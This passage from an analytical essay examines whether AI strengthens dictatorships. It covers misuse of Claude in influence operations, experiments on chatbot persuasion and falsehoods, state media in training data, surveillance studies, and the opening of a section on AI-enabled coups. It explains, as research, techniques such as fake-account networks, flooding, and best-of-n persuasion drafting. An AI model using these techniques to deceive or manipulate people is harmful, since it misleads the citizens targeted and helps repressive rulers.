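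The Malaysian operation was a commercial product. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a platform that combined census figures with millions of voter records and profiled all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The company used it to look for divisions over race, religion and royalty that a campaign could exploit. The platform also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*, which republished Russian and Chinese state media articles after removing any sign of their origin. The company sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

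AI also helps propagandists outside government. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 false headlines supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. An exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. Making propaganda easier to produce therefore doesn't favour rulers by itself. Rulers have an advantage because they can arrest a rival's propagandists and put their own on television.

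In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser estimated that a model would save a propagandist money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. The savings come from the fact that checking a draft takes much less time than writing one. If an editor can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the model breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Most of the remaining cost in his estimate was paying the editor. The Bangladeshi user largely removed that cost by having one program produce the stories in batches and another queue the videos for YouTube.

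Before current models existed, the Chinese company GoLaxy was planning a more ambitious system. Internal documents uncovered by Benson and Goldstein's team at Vanderbilt University describe it as profiling social media users and then engaging them through AI personas that adapt to each target (*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, 2026). Defense One (2025) reported that the firm had run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, which adds that most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy hoped to sell than of what it actually did to anyone.

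### Getting it seen

Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale that the investigator Ben Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Category Two content reaches either several communities on one platform or one community on several platforms. Category Three content spreads through several communities on several platforms, and Category Four content gets into the mainstream media. An operation reaches Category Six only if it prompts a policy response or includes a call to violence.

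Anthropic gave its lowest rating to a marketer in Kenya who had Claude write pro-government tweets in batches of 50. It put the Malaysian platform, the Iranian opposition group and a French advertising agency with some 70 fake news sites in Category Two. It put the Iranian state bodies, the Emirati network and the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three. Only the radio station in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. Anthropic did not rate the Russian state-media desks, but one of the posts it traced to them had about 2,000 views.

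Even these ratings may be too high for some of the operations. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the ones Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official's account, but the platform was built to generate fake views, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. On the other hand, Anthropic shut down some operations before they could find an audience, so their failure was partly due to the shutdowns rather than the propaganda.

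The Breakout Scale is also a poor guide to operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral. The Emirati user wrote files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates over Sudan. Those files could matter even if only a few dozen people read them. Even a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour.

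Anthropic found that the material reached the most real people when state media carried it over FM radio, shortwave, satellite and television, because those outlets already had audiences before they used Claude. Fake accounts struggle to get noticed in a foreign country with a free press, but a ruler who owns the main broadcasters already reaches most of his own citizens. The low ratings are therefore stronger evidence against fears of AI-driven influence abroad than against fears of its use at home, where the open question is whether the propaganda persuades the people who see it.

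### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

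Most propaganda is one-way, though. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some people a 200-word message written by a model. It shifted their views by about 7 points, and conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive. A state that only uses AI to write more articles gets the smaller effect, and human writers could already produce articles.

Opinions of politicians seem harder to shift than opinions of policies. In a *Nature* study summarised by Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American trial had 2,306 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Chatbots that supported the participant's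 own candidate strengthened existing views only slightly.

Newer models can be more persuasive than professional persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

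The researchers contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Since most of the effect of a single conversation fades, a government that wanted a lasting change would have to keep the conversations going.

AI can also change what people do. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and talking with a canvasser raised them by 7 pence, though neither effect was detectable when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. But a shift in opinion does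 not reliably predict a shift in action, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information, which change attitudes best, do less to get people to act. A regime may care mainly about whether people stay at home during a protest, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Many facts, little tailoring

GoLaxy's documents and the Malaysian platform are both based on the idea that propaganda works better when it is tailored to its recipient. The experiments give that idea little support. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told models what each participant thought and why, and trained some of the models on personal data such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and always less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly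 more persuasive than a generic one in the United States.

The amount of information mattered much more. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human debater, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

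Profiles may still be useful for deciding whom to approach or for threatening people, two uses the experiments did not test. But a government doesn't need a file on every citizen or an expensive model to write an effective message. Hackenburg and colleagues made the small Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive by having it draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one that another model predicted would persuade best. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

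Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and the most persuasive versions of the AI got about 30% of their claims wrong. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots campaigning for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than chatbots campaigning for their opponents.

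The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, however, the number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. Lying therefore does little to help or hurt a propagandist, at least until events expose the lie.

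### Citizens who hear only one side

All these experiments took place in democracies, with volunteers who knew they were in a study and gave it their attention. In the 2026 study, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Both teams led by Hackenburg doubt that many people would spend that long arguing about politics with a machine outside a survey. If one adult in a hundred did so, a 12.9-point effect would move average opinion by 0.13 points, falling to 0.02 points by the follow-up. A state could force people to take part, perhaps through schools or workplaces, but reluctant listeners may be harder to convince than volunteers.

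Distrust can make a chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found this in an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, some of whom were told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning also helped. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship for forty years may distrust a state-run chatbot without any warning. But distrust doesn't always prevent persuasion. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted.

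A media monopoly could also make persuasion last longer. After the experiment, British participants went back to newspapers, friends and politicians who argued the other side, which may be one reason the effects faded. In a closed country, people have more trouble finding the other side and hear the official message again every evening. But if persuasion depends on new facts, a government that has repeated its case for decades has few left to offer. The Beijing students who began reading foreign news in Chen and Yang's study changed their views of the government, so opinions formed under a monopoly can be fragile once it weakens.

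How persuasive AI propaganda is also depends on the subject. Most people have no settled opinion on the details of transport policy, and a chatbot can easily draw on more information about it than they have. But they know from experience whether the local police take bribes and whether their wages cover the rent. A regime would probably find it easier to persuade its citizens about a foreign war than about their own lives.

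### Propaganda that persuades nobody

Dictatorships produce a lot of propaganda that their citizens ignore or mock. Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) offers an explanation. A government that can fill every classroom, newspaper and billboard with slogans, and make people sit through them, shows that it has money, organisation and control. A weak government could not do this. Citizens may therefore dismiss a slogan's message and still infer from its presence that the regime is strong.

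Huang tested this with a survey of Chinese university students. Those who had received more political education from the state were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime was good at maintaining order and less willing to take part in dissent. In Kuran's terms, the propaganda did not change private belief *x* but made joining the opposition seem riskier.

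If this theory is right, AI is less useful to a ruler than one might expect. The signal works because weak governments cannot afford to copy it. If a man in a Bangladeshi village can produce hundreds of fake news stories, a flood of posts no longer proves that anyone powerful is behind it. Parades, compulsory classes and control of every television channel are still expensive, so they can still send the signal, but language models do little to help with them.

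Fake supporters can work differently, by lowering *S*, the expected size of the opposition. A thousand fake accounts praising the government on a social network might make a critic feel alone even if none of their posts is convincing. This should work best while people don't suspect it. Once they know that fake accounts are easy to create, they may discount the government's real supporters too, though they may also mistake real critics for bots.

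Flooding can also work even if nobody believes the posts. A government can hide news of a protest without deleting it, by publishing so much other material that few people come across the news. In a 2017 paper, King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a district propaganda office in China to estimate that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The posts mostly praised the country or changed the subject, rarely argued with critics, and came in bursts when people might otherwise have organised. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* describes Chinese bot networks on Western platforms that have tried to drown out news of protests in China.

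A model could write 448 million posts of 30 tokens each for about $6,700, at the price given earlier of 50 cents per million output tokens. Posting them from believable accounts would cost far more. China managed this volume before language models, so AI would mainly save its officials time. A poorer government that never had enough officials to write so many posts could now produce them, but it would still need to get them onto platforms that people use.

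*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Carter and Carter that associates exposure to state media with less protest. Persuasion, signalling or distraction could each explain this link. The research covers propaganda written by people, and no comparable evidence yet exists for propaganda written by AI.

### State media inside the chatbot

Text that a state publishes for people also ends up in the training data of language models. The experiment described earlier, in which Chinese state news made Llama 2's answers more favorable to Beijing, is one of six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They also searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated.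 Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Commercial chatbots show the pattern one would expect from such data. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. Waight and colleagues then studied 37 countries that each had one dominant language. When asked in that language, the models gave answers that were more favourable to the government in countries with less media freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the more recent GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows that state media can produce the effect.

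For a propagandist, this route avoids some of the difficulties of fake accounts, because the user starts the conversation and an American chatbot doesn't look like a mouthpiece for Beijing. But the studies measured the chatbots' answers, not whether those answers changed readers' opinions. A slightly kinder description of a ministry is also a much weaker intervention than 37 factual claims generated to persuade.

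Li and colleagues extracted 118 million articles by state media in 136 countries from two large collections of web pages used to train AI models. Outlets under state control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This increase doesn't show that dictatorships have come to dominate English training data. All state media together made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The "controlled" group also includes Voice of America and other US government broadcasters, which a monitoring project reclassified in 2025. These broadcasters supplied more of the group's English pages than Russia did.

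Some of the late rise in state media's share was an unintended result of independent outlets blocking the software that collects web pages for AI training. Many did so after mid-2024 to stop AI companies from using their work. The number of pages collected from independent outlets then fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

The effect could be greater in languages with little text online. State media of all kinds supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. A developer who wants a model to speak Uyghur has few other sources.

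Governments can also influence answers after training, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Developers can remove some of this material if they look for it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered their Russian text by topic, because Russian law had suppressed opposing views and left the state's version over-represented. The paper also cites a network of more than 190 websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024 for spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe.

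## Do regimes that use these tools last longer?

Cheaper repression prolongs a regime only if it prevents something that would have brought the regime down. Most studies examine whether digital tools reduce protest, which is easier to measure than regime survival because protests are common and regimes seldom fall. The most thorough of these studies is about China.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

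*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines several sets of records, including news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. A finance ministry database of nearly three million government contracts shows which local police forces bought facial-recognition systems, and when. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

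The police tended to buy more facial recognition systems after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centred on one city, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), police contracts for facial recognition rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the systems, forces were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires had desk jobs.

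This makes it hard to measure whether the systems work. If the police buy them where people protest, places with more AI may have more protests even if the AI is effective. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. They fed 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, into a statistical procedure that looked for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same protest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

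unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather),

with adjustments for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country. In the basic version, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation of protest-prone weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation above average, it raised unrest by 0.69, or a quarter less. The reduction was larger where the police had bought both AI and cameras, while cameras alone made no difference.

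Better-run cities might buy more AI and also have fewer protests, so the researchers also tested AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. This AI did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather on protests. Past unrest didn't either, so the result is unlikely to come from local people having already given up on protest.

The evidence is still not conclusive. The result for police AI was significant at the 5% level or only at the 10% level, depending on which local conditions the researchers adjusted for. If police AI had no effect, a result significant at the 10% level would still occur by chance up to one time in ten. The corresponding estimate for non-police AI was −0.04, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between them could also be due to chance.

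The reduction of a quarter is in how strongly unrest responded to the weather, not in total unrest. By the same estimates, prefectures with more police AI had about as much unrest as the others in three-month periods with average weather. That comparison is less reliable, because the police equip the places where they expect trouble. But protest in China has not disappeared. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes the authorities cracking down on "small but multiplying protests" in 2025.

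Beraja and colleagues also followed facial-recognition firms after each won its first police contract in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers call the resulting cycle an "AI-tocracy": unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help firms develop better AI, and the AI helps the police control unrest.

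If this cycle is strong, repression costs a dictatorship less than economists have usually assumed, because the money also supports a successful industry. The cycle may be weaker for language models. Facial-recognition firms gain a great deal from police data, such as millions of labelled faces, whereas developers train language models mostly on text they can collect without the police. Chinese police can also download a capable open-weight model for free, so their use of it does little to finance the next one.

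In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Martin Beraja, one of the study's economists, says the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The researchers interpret their findings as showing that AI contributes to China's coercive power, but not that it is the main reason for the country's political stability. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout the period studied, so the study cannot show whether AI made the party any less likely to fall. The data also end before anyone could buy a useful language model.

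### From fewer protests to longer rule

Testing whether regimes that use these tools last longer requires data on many regimes, including some that fell. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) scored dictatorships on six practices, including monitoring and censoring social media, filtering websites and shutting down the internet. Between 2001 and 2017, 41 of the regimes collapsed for reasons other than a foreign invasion. The annual hazard, which is the probability that a surviving regime falls in a given year, was about 3.7%.

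Regimes that scored one point higher for digital repression, slightly more than a standard deviation, were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to end in a given year. If digital repression caused that difference, the effect would be large. A regime with a constant 3.7% annual risk of ending has a 47% chance of surviving another 20 years, and lowering the risk to 2.4% raises that chance to 62%.

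However, this result comes from comparing different regimes. A dictatorship with a disciplined ruling party and loyal police may be good at both censoring the internet and staying in power, even if the censorship has little to do with its survival. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income, digital capacity and regime type, but nobody can fully measure loyalty. When they looked at whether a given regime became less likely to collapse as it increased its digital repression, the effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Even the difference between regimes was no longer significant when they used two other standard methods. With only 41 collapses to study, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

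Their evidence on protest is stronger. When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, its probability of facing at least one protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%.

The drop in protests seems too small to explain the longer survival. Protests brought down 23% of the regimes that fell in this period. If digital repression makes protests about 9% less common, and regimes fall to protest 9% less often as a result, their total hazard drops by only about 2%, from 3.7% to a little over 3.6%. That is less than 0.1 points, while the gap between more and less repressive regimes is 1.3 points. Digital repression might explain more of the gap if it mainly stops the largest protests, or if it helps rulers win elections and watch their rivals. But the simplest explanation is that most of the gap comes from other differences between the regimes.

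Protest counts can also mislead. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) points out that governments decide how much to spend on preventing protest based on what they expect their opponents to do, and that opponents also anticipate the government's actions. Few protests may therefore mean that people are afraid to march, or that they have little to protest about. And if governments spend most where they feel least safe, heavy use of these tools can coincide with a high risk of collapse even if the tools reduce that risk.

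Some of the regimes that used these tools most heavily still fell. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest average score for digital repression of the 89 the researchers ranked, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011.

Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings also rose. They argue that surveillance helps a regime find the people it most wants to hurt, so it can use violence with less risk of a public backlash. Gohdes, in *Repression in the Digital Age*, uses detailed data on the Syrian war and evidence from Iran to argue that a government that fears for its survival can support violence by its security forces either by cutting off the internet or by leaving it on and monitoring it. In Syria, Gohdes found that killings were more targeted where the government could monitor the internet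 and more indiscriminate where it could not. The Assad regime could both monitor the internet and cut it off, but armed rebels still overthrew it in December 2024.

### Cheaper than buying everyone off

Dictators build roads, clinics and schools partly to keep people content. The political scientist Xu Xu argues that they do so partly because they can't tell who opposes them. A ruler who doesn't know which farmer is about to organise a protest may have to spend money on the whole county to win that farmer over. Once surveillance identifies the farmer, arresting him is cheaper. As *How Authoritarianism Transforms* summarises the finding, more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which reduces what the dictator has to spend on winning people over.

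Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems. Once they had the systems, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also provided fewer public goods, which hurt many people who had never opposed the government.

Spending less on public services could help or hurt the regime's survival. A ruler who spends less on clinics has more money to reward generals and ministers, who are often the greater danger to him, but he also gives ordinary citizens more reason to dislike him. In Kuran's terms, surveillance makes it riskier to join the opposition, while worse services shift private opinion in the opposition's favour. The regime may then look stable for years but have fewer supporters if the surveillance ever fails.

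Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese politics, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends chiefly on people and organisation rather than technology. The Communist Party has members in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods across the country, and the police and other bodies recruit informants there. Pei estimates that informants make up roughly 1% of the population, or about 14 million people. They can report things that cameras don't pick up, such as a neighbour's remark over dinner or a rumour that workers are planning to strike.

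If Pei is right, a government that buys China's cameras without building an organization like the Chinese Communist Party will benefit from them much less than China does. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people after buying AI, but this does not contradict Pei, because most informants are not police employees. Language models weaken Pei's point a little, since they can read private messages and pose as members of a chat group, but they still depend on people writing things down.

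East Germany had an even denser network, with one spy for every 66 citizens according to an estimate cited by Frantz and colleagues. The regime nevertheless collapsed within months in 1989, after the Soviet Union made clear that it would not send troops to save the government. The secret police, the Stasi, had plenty of information about the opposition, but by October the government was unwilling to shoot the crowds in Leipzig.

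The effects of East Germany's spying outlasted the regime. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of the country's internal district borders, where the density of informants differed partly for administrative reasons. They found that, long after reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other and public institutions less. People in these counties also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed.

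Distrust of this kind makes it harder to organise, so in principle it could help a dictatorship survive, although it did not save East Germany's. The distrust may also depend on the spy being a friend or colleague. Someone who learns that a machine has read his messages has reason to distrust his phone, but not necessarily his friends or relatives. The effect might be closer to the East German one if people learned that a member of their chat group was software working for the police.

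### Selling surveillance abroad

Most governments cannot develop facial recognition or a national monitoring system themselves, but they can buy one. Beraja and colleagues matched the Chinese firms in their study to 176 export deals, using press reports and a collection of sources on AI surveillance in 75 countries. That collection includes a "safe city" system that Huawei supplied to Laos. Frantz and colleagues report that Huawei had put its surveillance technology into more than a dozen authoritarian states, and that Israeli companies had sold espionage and intelligence-gathering software to governments including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. Companies in democracies also supply authoritarian states. The German company Bosch, for example, provided security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau.

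Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and that they bought more of it in years of domestic unrest. They were not especially likely to buy AI from the United States or other advanced technology from China. The quality of the buyers' institutions declined around the time of the purchases, but the leaders who bought the AI may have caused the decline by other means.

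Governments that buy these tools in a crisis will fall more often than governments that are not in crisis, even if the tools help them. The researchers had already met this problem inside China, and nobody has yet solved it for whole countries. The export figures therefore show that the tools are spreading, but not that they keep the buyers in power.

Control over networks may matter as much as the software. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg, in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age*, argue that dictators are wary of letting foreigners invest in their internet infrastructure but often need the money. Investment from other autocracies lets them expand internet access and still use the network for repression. They expect the most repressive governments to rely most on such investors.

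Language models could reduce the need to import these tools. Mali's intelligence service, for example, got its Lakana 360 platform from a single consultant using Claude rather than from a large foreign supplier.

### Five governments under pressure

The statistical studies mostly cover older tools. More recent evidence comes from countries where the public seriously challenged the national government after October 2022, through protests or elections, and where that government had used digital censorship, surveillance or AI propaganda. China, Bangladesh, Nepal, Iran and Hungary all meet these criteria, which don't depend on who won. Other countries meet them too. According to Freedom House, mass protests in Georgia lasted throughout 2025 without removing the ruling party from power, and violence against protesters around Tanzania's election that year killed at least 1,000 people while the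 president stayed in office.

China had the most AI of the five. In November 2022, ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, and many Chinese believed that covid barriers had trapped them. The White Paper protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days. Cameras had not prevented the protests, but protesters and lawyers told the *New York Times* that police were using phone data and facial recognition to find people who had taken part. The protests soon faded, but the government also dropped most of its covid restrictions in early December. Some people may have stayed at home because they were afraid and others because they had got what they wanted, so it is unclear how much the surveillance contributed.

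Bangladesh's government fell despite extensive digital repression. Its average score in Frantz and colleagues' data was the 14th highest of the 89 regimes, and Vesteinsson (2026), in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, describes expansive censorship and surveillance under Sheikh Hasina. When students protested against job quotas in July 2024, the authorities cut off the internet and the security forces killed hundreds of people, but the protests grew. Hasina fled on 5 August, after the army had made clear that it would not fire on the crowds to enforce a curfew. Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) credits a student-led uprising with removing the leadership. There is little sign that Hasina's government relied on language models, so its fall is better evidence of the limits of older surveillance, though a better model would not have made the soldiers more willing to fire on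 the crowds.

For two years running after Hasina's fall, internet freedom improved more in Bangladesh than in any other country Freedom House assessed. The V-Dem Institute, which classifies political systems as a whole, nevertheless moved the country into its most autocratic category in 2025, when an unelected interim government was in charge. Hasina's removal had made the internet freer but had not immediately produced a democracy.

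Nepal is better evidence about censorship than about whether AI protects dictators, because V-Dem still classed it as a democracy at the end of 2025. In September 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, and the police shot and killed 19 of them on the first day. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. As with Instagram in China, the ban took away something that people used every day. Using AI to quietly remove individual posts might have caused less anger, but the government did not control the platforms that would have had to do it.

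Iran's regime has survived much more. After a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities arrested more than 21,000 people in a crackdown on alleged spying and collaboration, Freedom House reports. Protests over the economy began in Tehran that December and spread across the country. In January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of people, with some estimates as high as 30,000, and imprisoned around 50,000, according to Vesteinsson. Some were imprisoned only for posting on social media. The government also shut down almost the entire internet for 20 days. In late February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli airstrike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. New protests began on 17 November 2026 and continued into early December.

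Iran has used AI for surveillance, but it ended the January protests mostly with older methods. The shutdown may have kept the police from reading some of the messages they wanted to see. One Iranian unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, and the state imprisoned almost eight times as many in January. AI may have helped the police choose whom to arrest, but nobody has established how often.

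Later in the war, Iran combined the two approaches. Most of the population was offline for about 88 days from late February. By May, phone companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages that restored access to the global internet at five times the usual price, and customers had to consent to surveillance. This kept some businesses running and left the state with fewer users to watch. If other governments copy this system, they will need less AI to monitor the internet because fewer people will be online.

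Viktor Orbán, who had governed Hungary since 2010, lost the April 2026 election by a wide margin to the party of his main rival, Péter Magyar, and conceded. Orbán's allies controlled much of the media, his government had bought the Pegasus spyware, and his camp circulated AI-generated videos attacking Magyar. V-Dem classed Hungary as an autocracy at the end of 2025, while Freedom House still rated it Partly Free.

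AI propaganda may have gained Orbán some votes, but not enough to win. Hungarians could read independent news online and hear Magyar for themselves, and they knew what had happened to prices and hospitals. Orbán also had no army ready to keep him in office after a defeat, and he did not try to stay.

The two autocracies in this group that survived, China and Iran, had both advanced surveillance and security forces that carried out orders. Bangladesh's army refused orders, and Orbán accepted the election result. These differences explain the outcomes at least as well as how much AI each regime used. The five cases show that digital repression does not guarantee survival, but they are too few to rule out that it sometimes decides the outcome.

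### Why the global trend is weak evidence

The world has become less democratic while AI has improved. V-Dem counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The number of closed autocracies, which lack meaningful multiparty elections for the top office, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Freedom House recorded a twentieth consecutive year of decline in global freedom, which fell in 54 countries and rose in 35. Its separate survey of internet freedom found a sixteenth year of decline.

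Global freedom had been falling for nearly 17 years when ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so language models could not have started the decline. V-Dem's measure of the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person peaked in 2003. AI could still have made the later part of the decline worse, but its effect can't be separated from that of existing causes using the trend alone.

Causes other than AI are easier to see. Freedom House attributes the largest losses of freedom in the past 20 years to armed conflict, coups, elected leaders who weakened democratic institutions, and crackdowns by authoritarian rulers. AI may have helped with some of the crackdowns, but it played little part when armed men stormed Guinea-Bissau's election commission in November 2025 and destroyed the ballots. Nine African countries have had coups since 2019, and coups end autocracies as well as democracies.

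Causation can also run in the opposite direction. A leader who has decided to jail his opponents has more use for surveillance, so he may buy AI because his country is becoming more autocratic. AI purchases and autocracy would then rise together even if the AI had no effect.

These indices also measure how free people are, not how secure their rulers are. Freedom House reports that 71% of the countries it rated Not Free in 2005 were still Not Free 20 years later. Syria is one of them, even though the Assad family lost power there after more than half a century. A country's score can also get worse because a frightened ruler is arresting more people. Re: Russia, an analysis site, reports that Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers the current wave of autocratisation much slower than those of the twentieth century and typically less consolidated.

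Language models are also too new for survival statistics to show whether they help regimes last. If the world's 92 autocracies fell at a rate of 3.7% a year, about 14 would fall in four years. If language models cut that rate by a third in all of them, about nine would fall. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of five. The real effect would be even harder to detect, because some governments started using these models years before others and many have not said whether they use them. It might eventually be possible to compare early and late adopters fairly, but only if outsiders can find out which governments used which models, and when.

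## Could today's AI help someone seize power?

A ruler who already commands a secret police force can add AI to it, but someone who wants to take power must first get soldiers, officials and engineers to obey him instead of the present government. He will still need their cooperation afterwards. The researcher Tom Davidson, interviewed for Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. AI could help a plotter win people's cooperation, or it could do their work so that he no longer needs them.

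### Backing the likely winner

A coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than as a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed.

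Officers want to end up on the winning side in a coup. Many also fear starting a civil war like Spain's, which grew out of a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says some officers backed the side that seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other.

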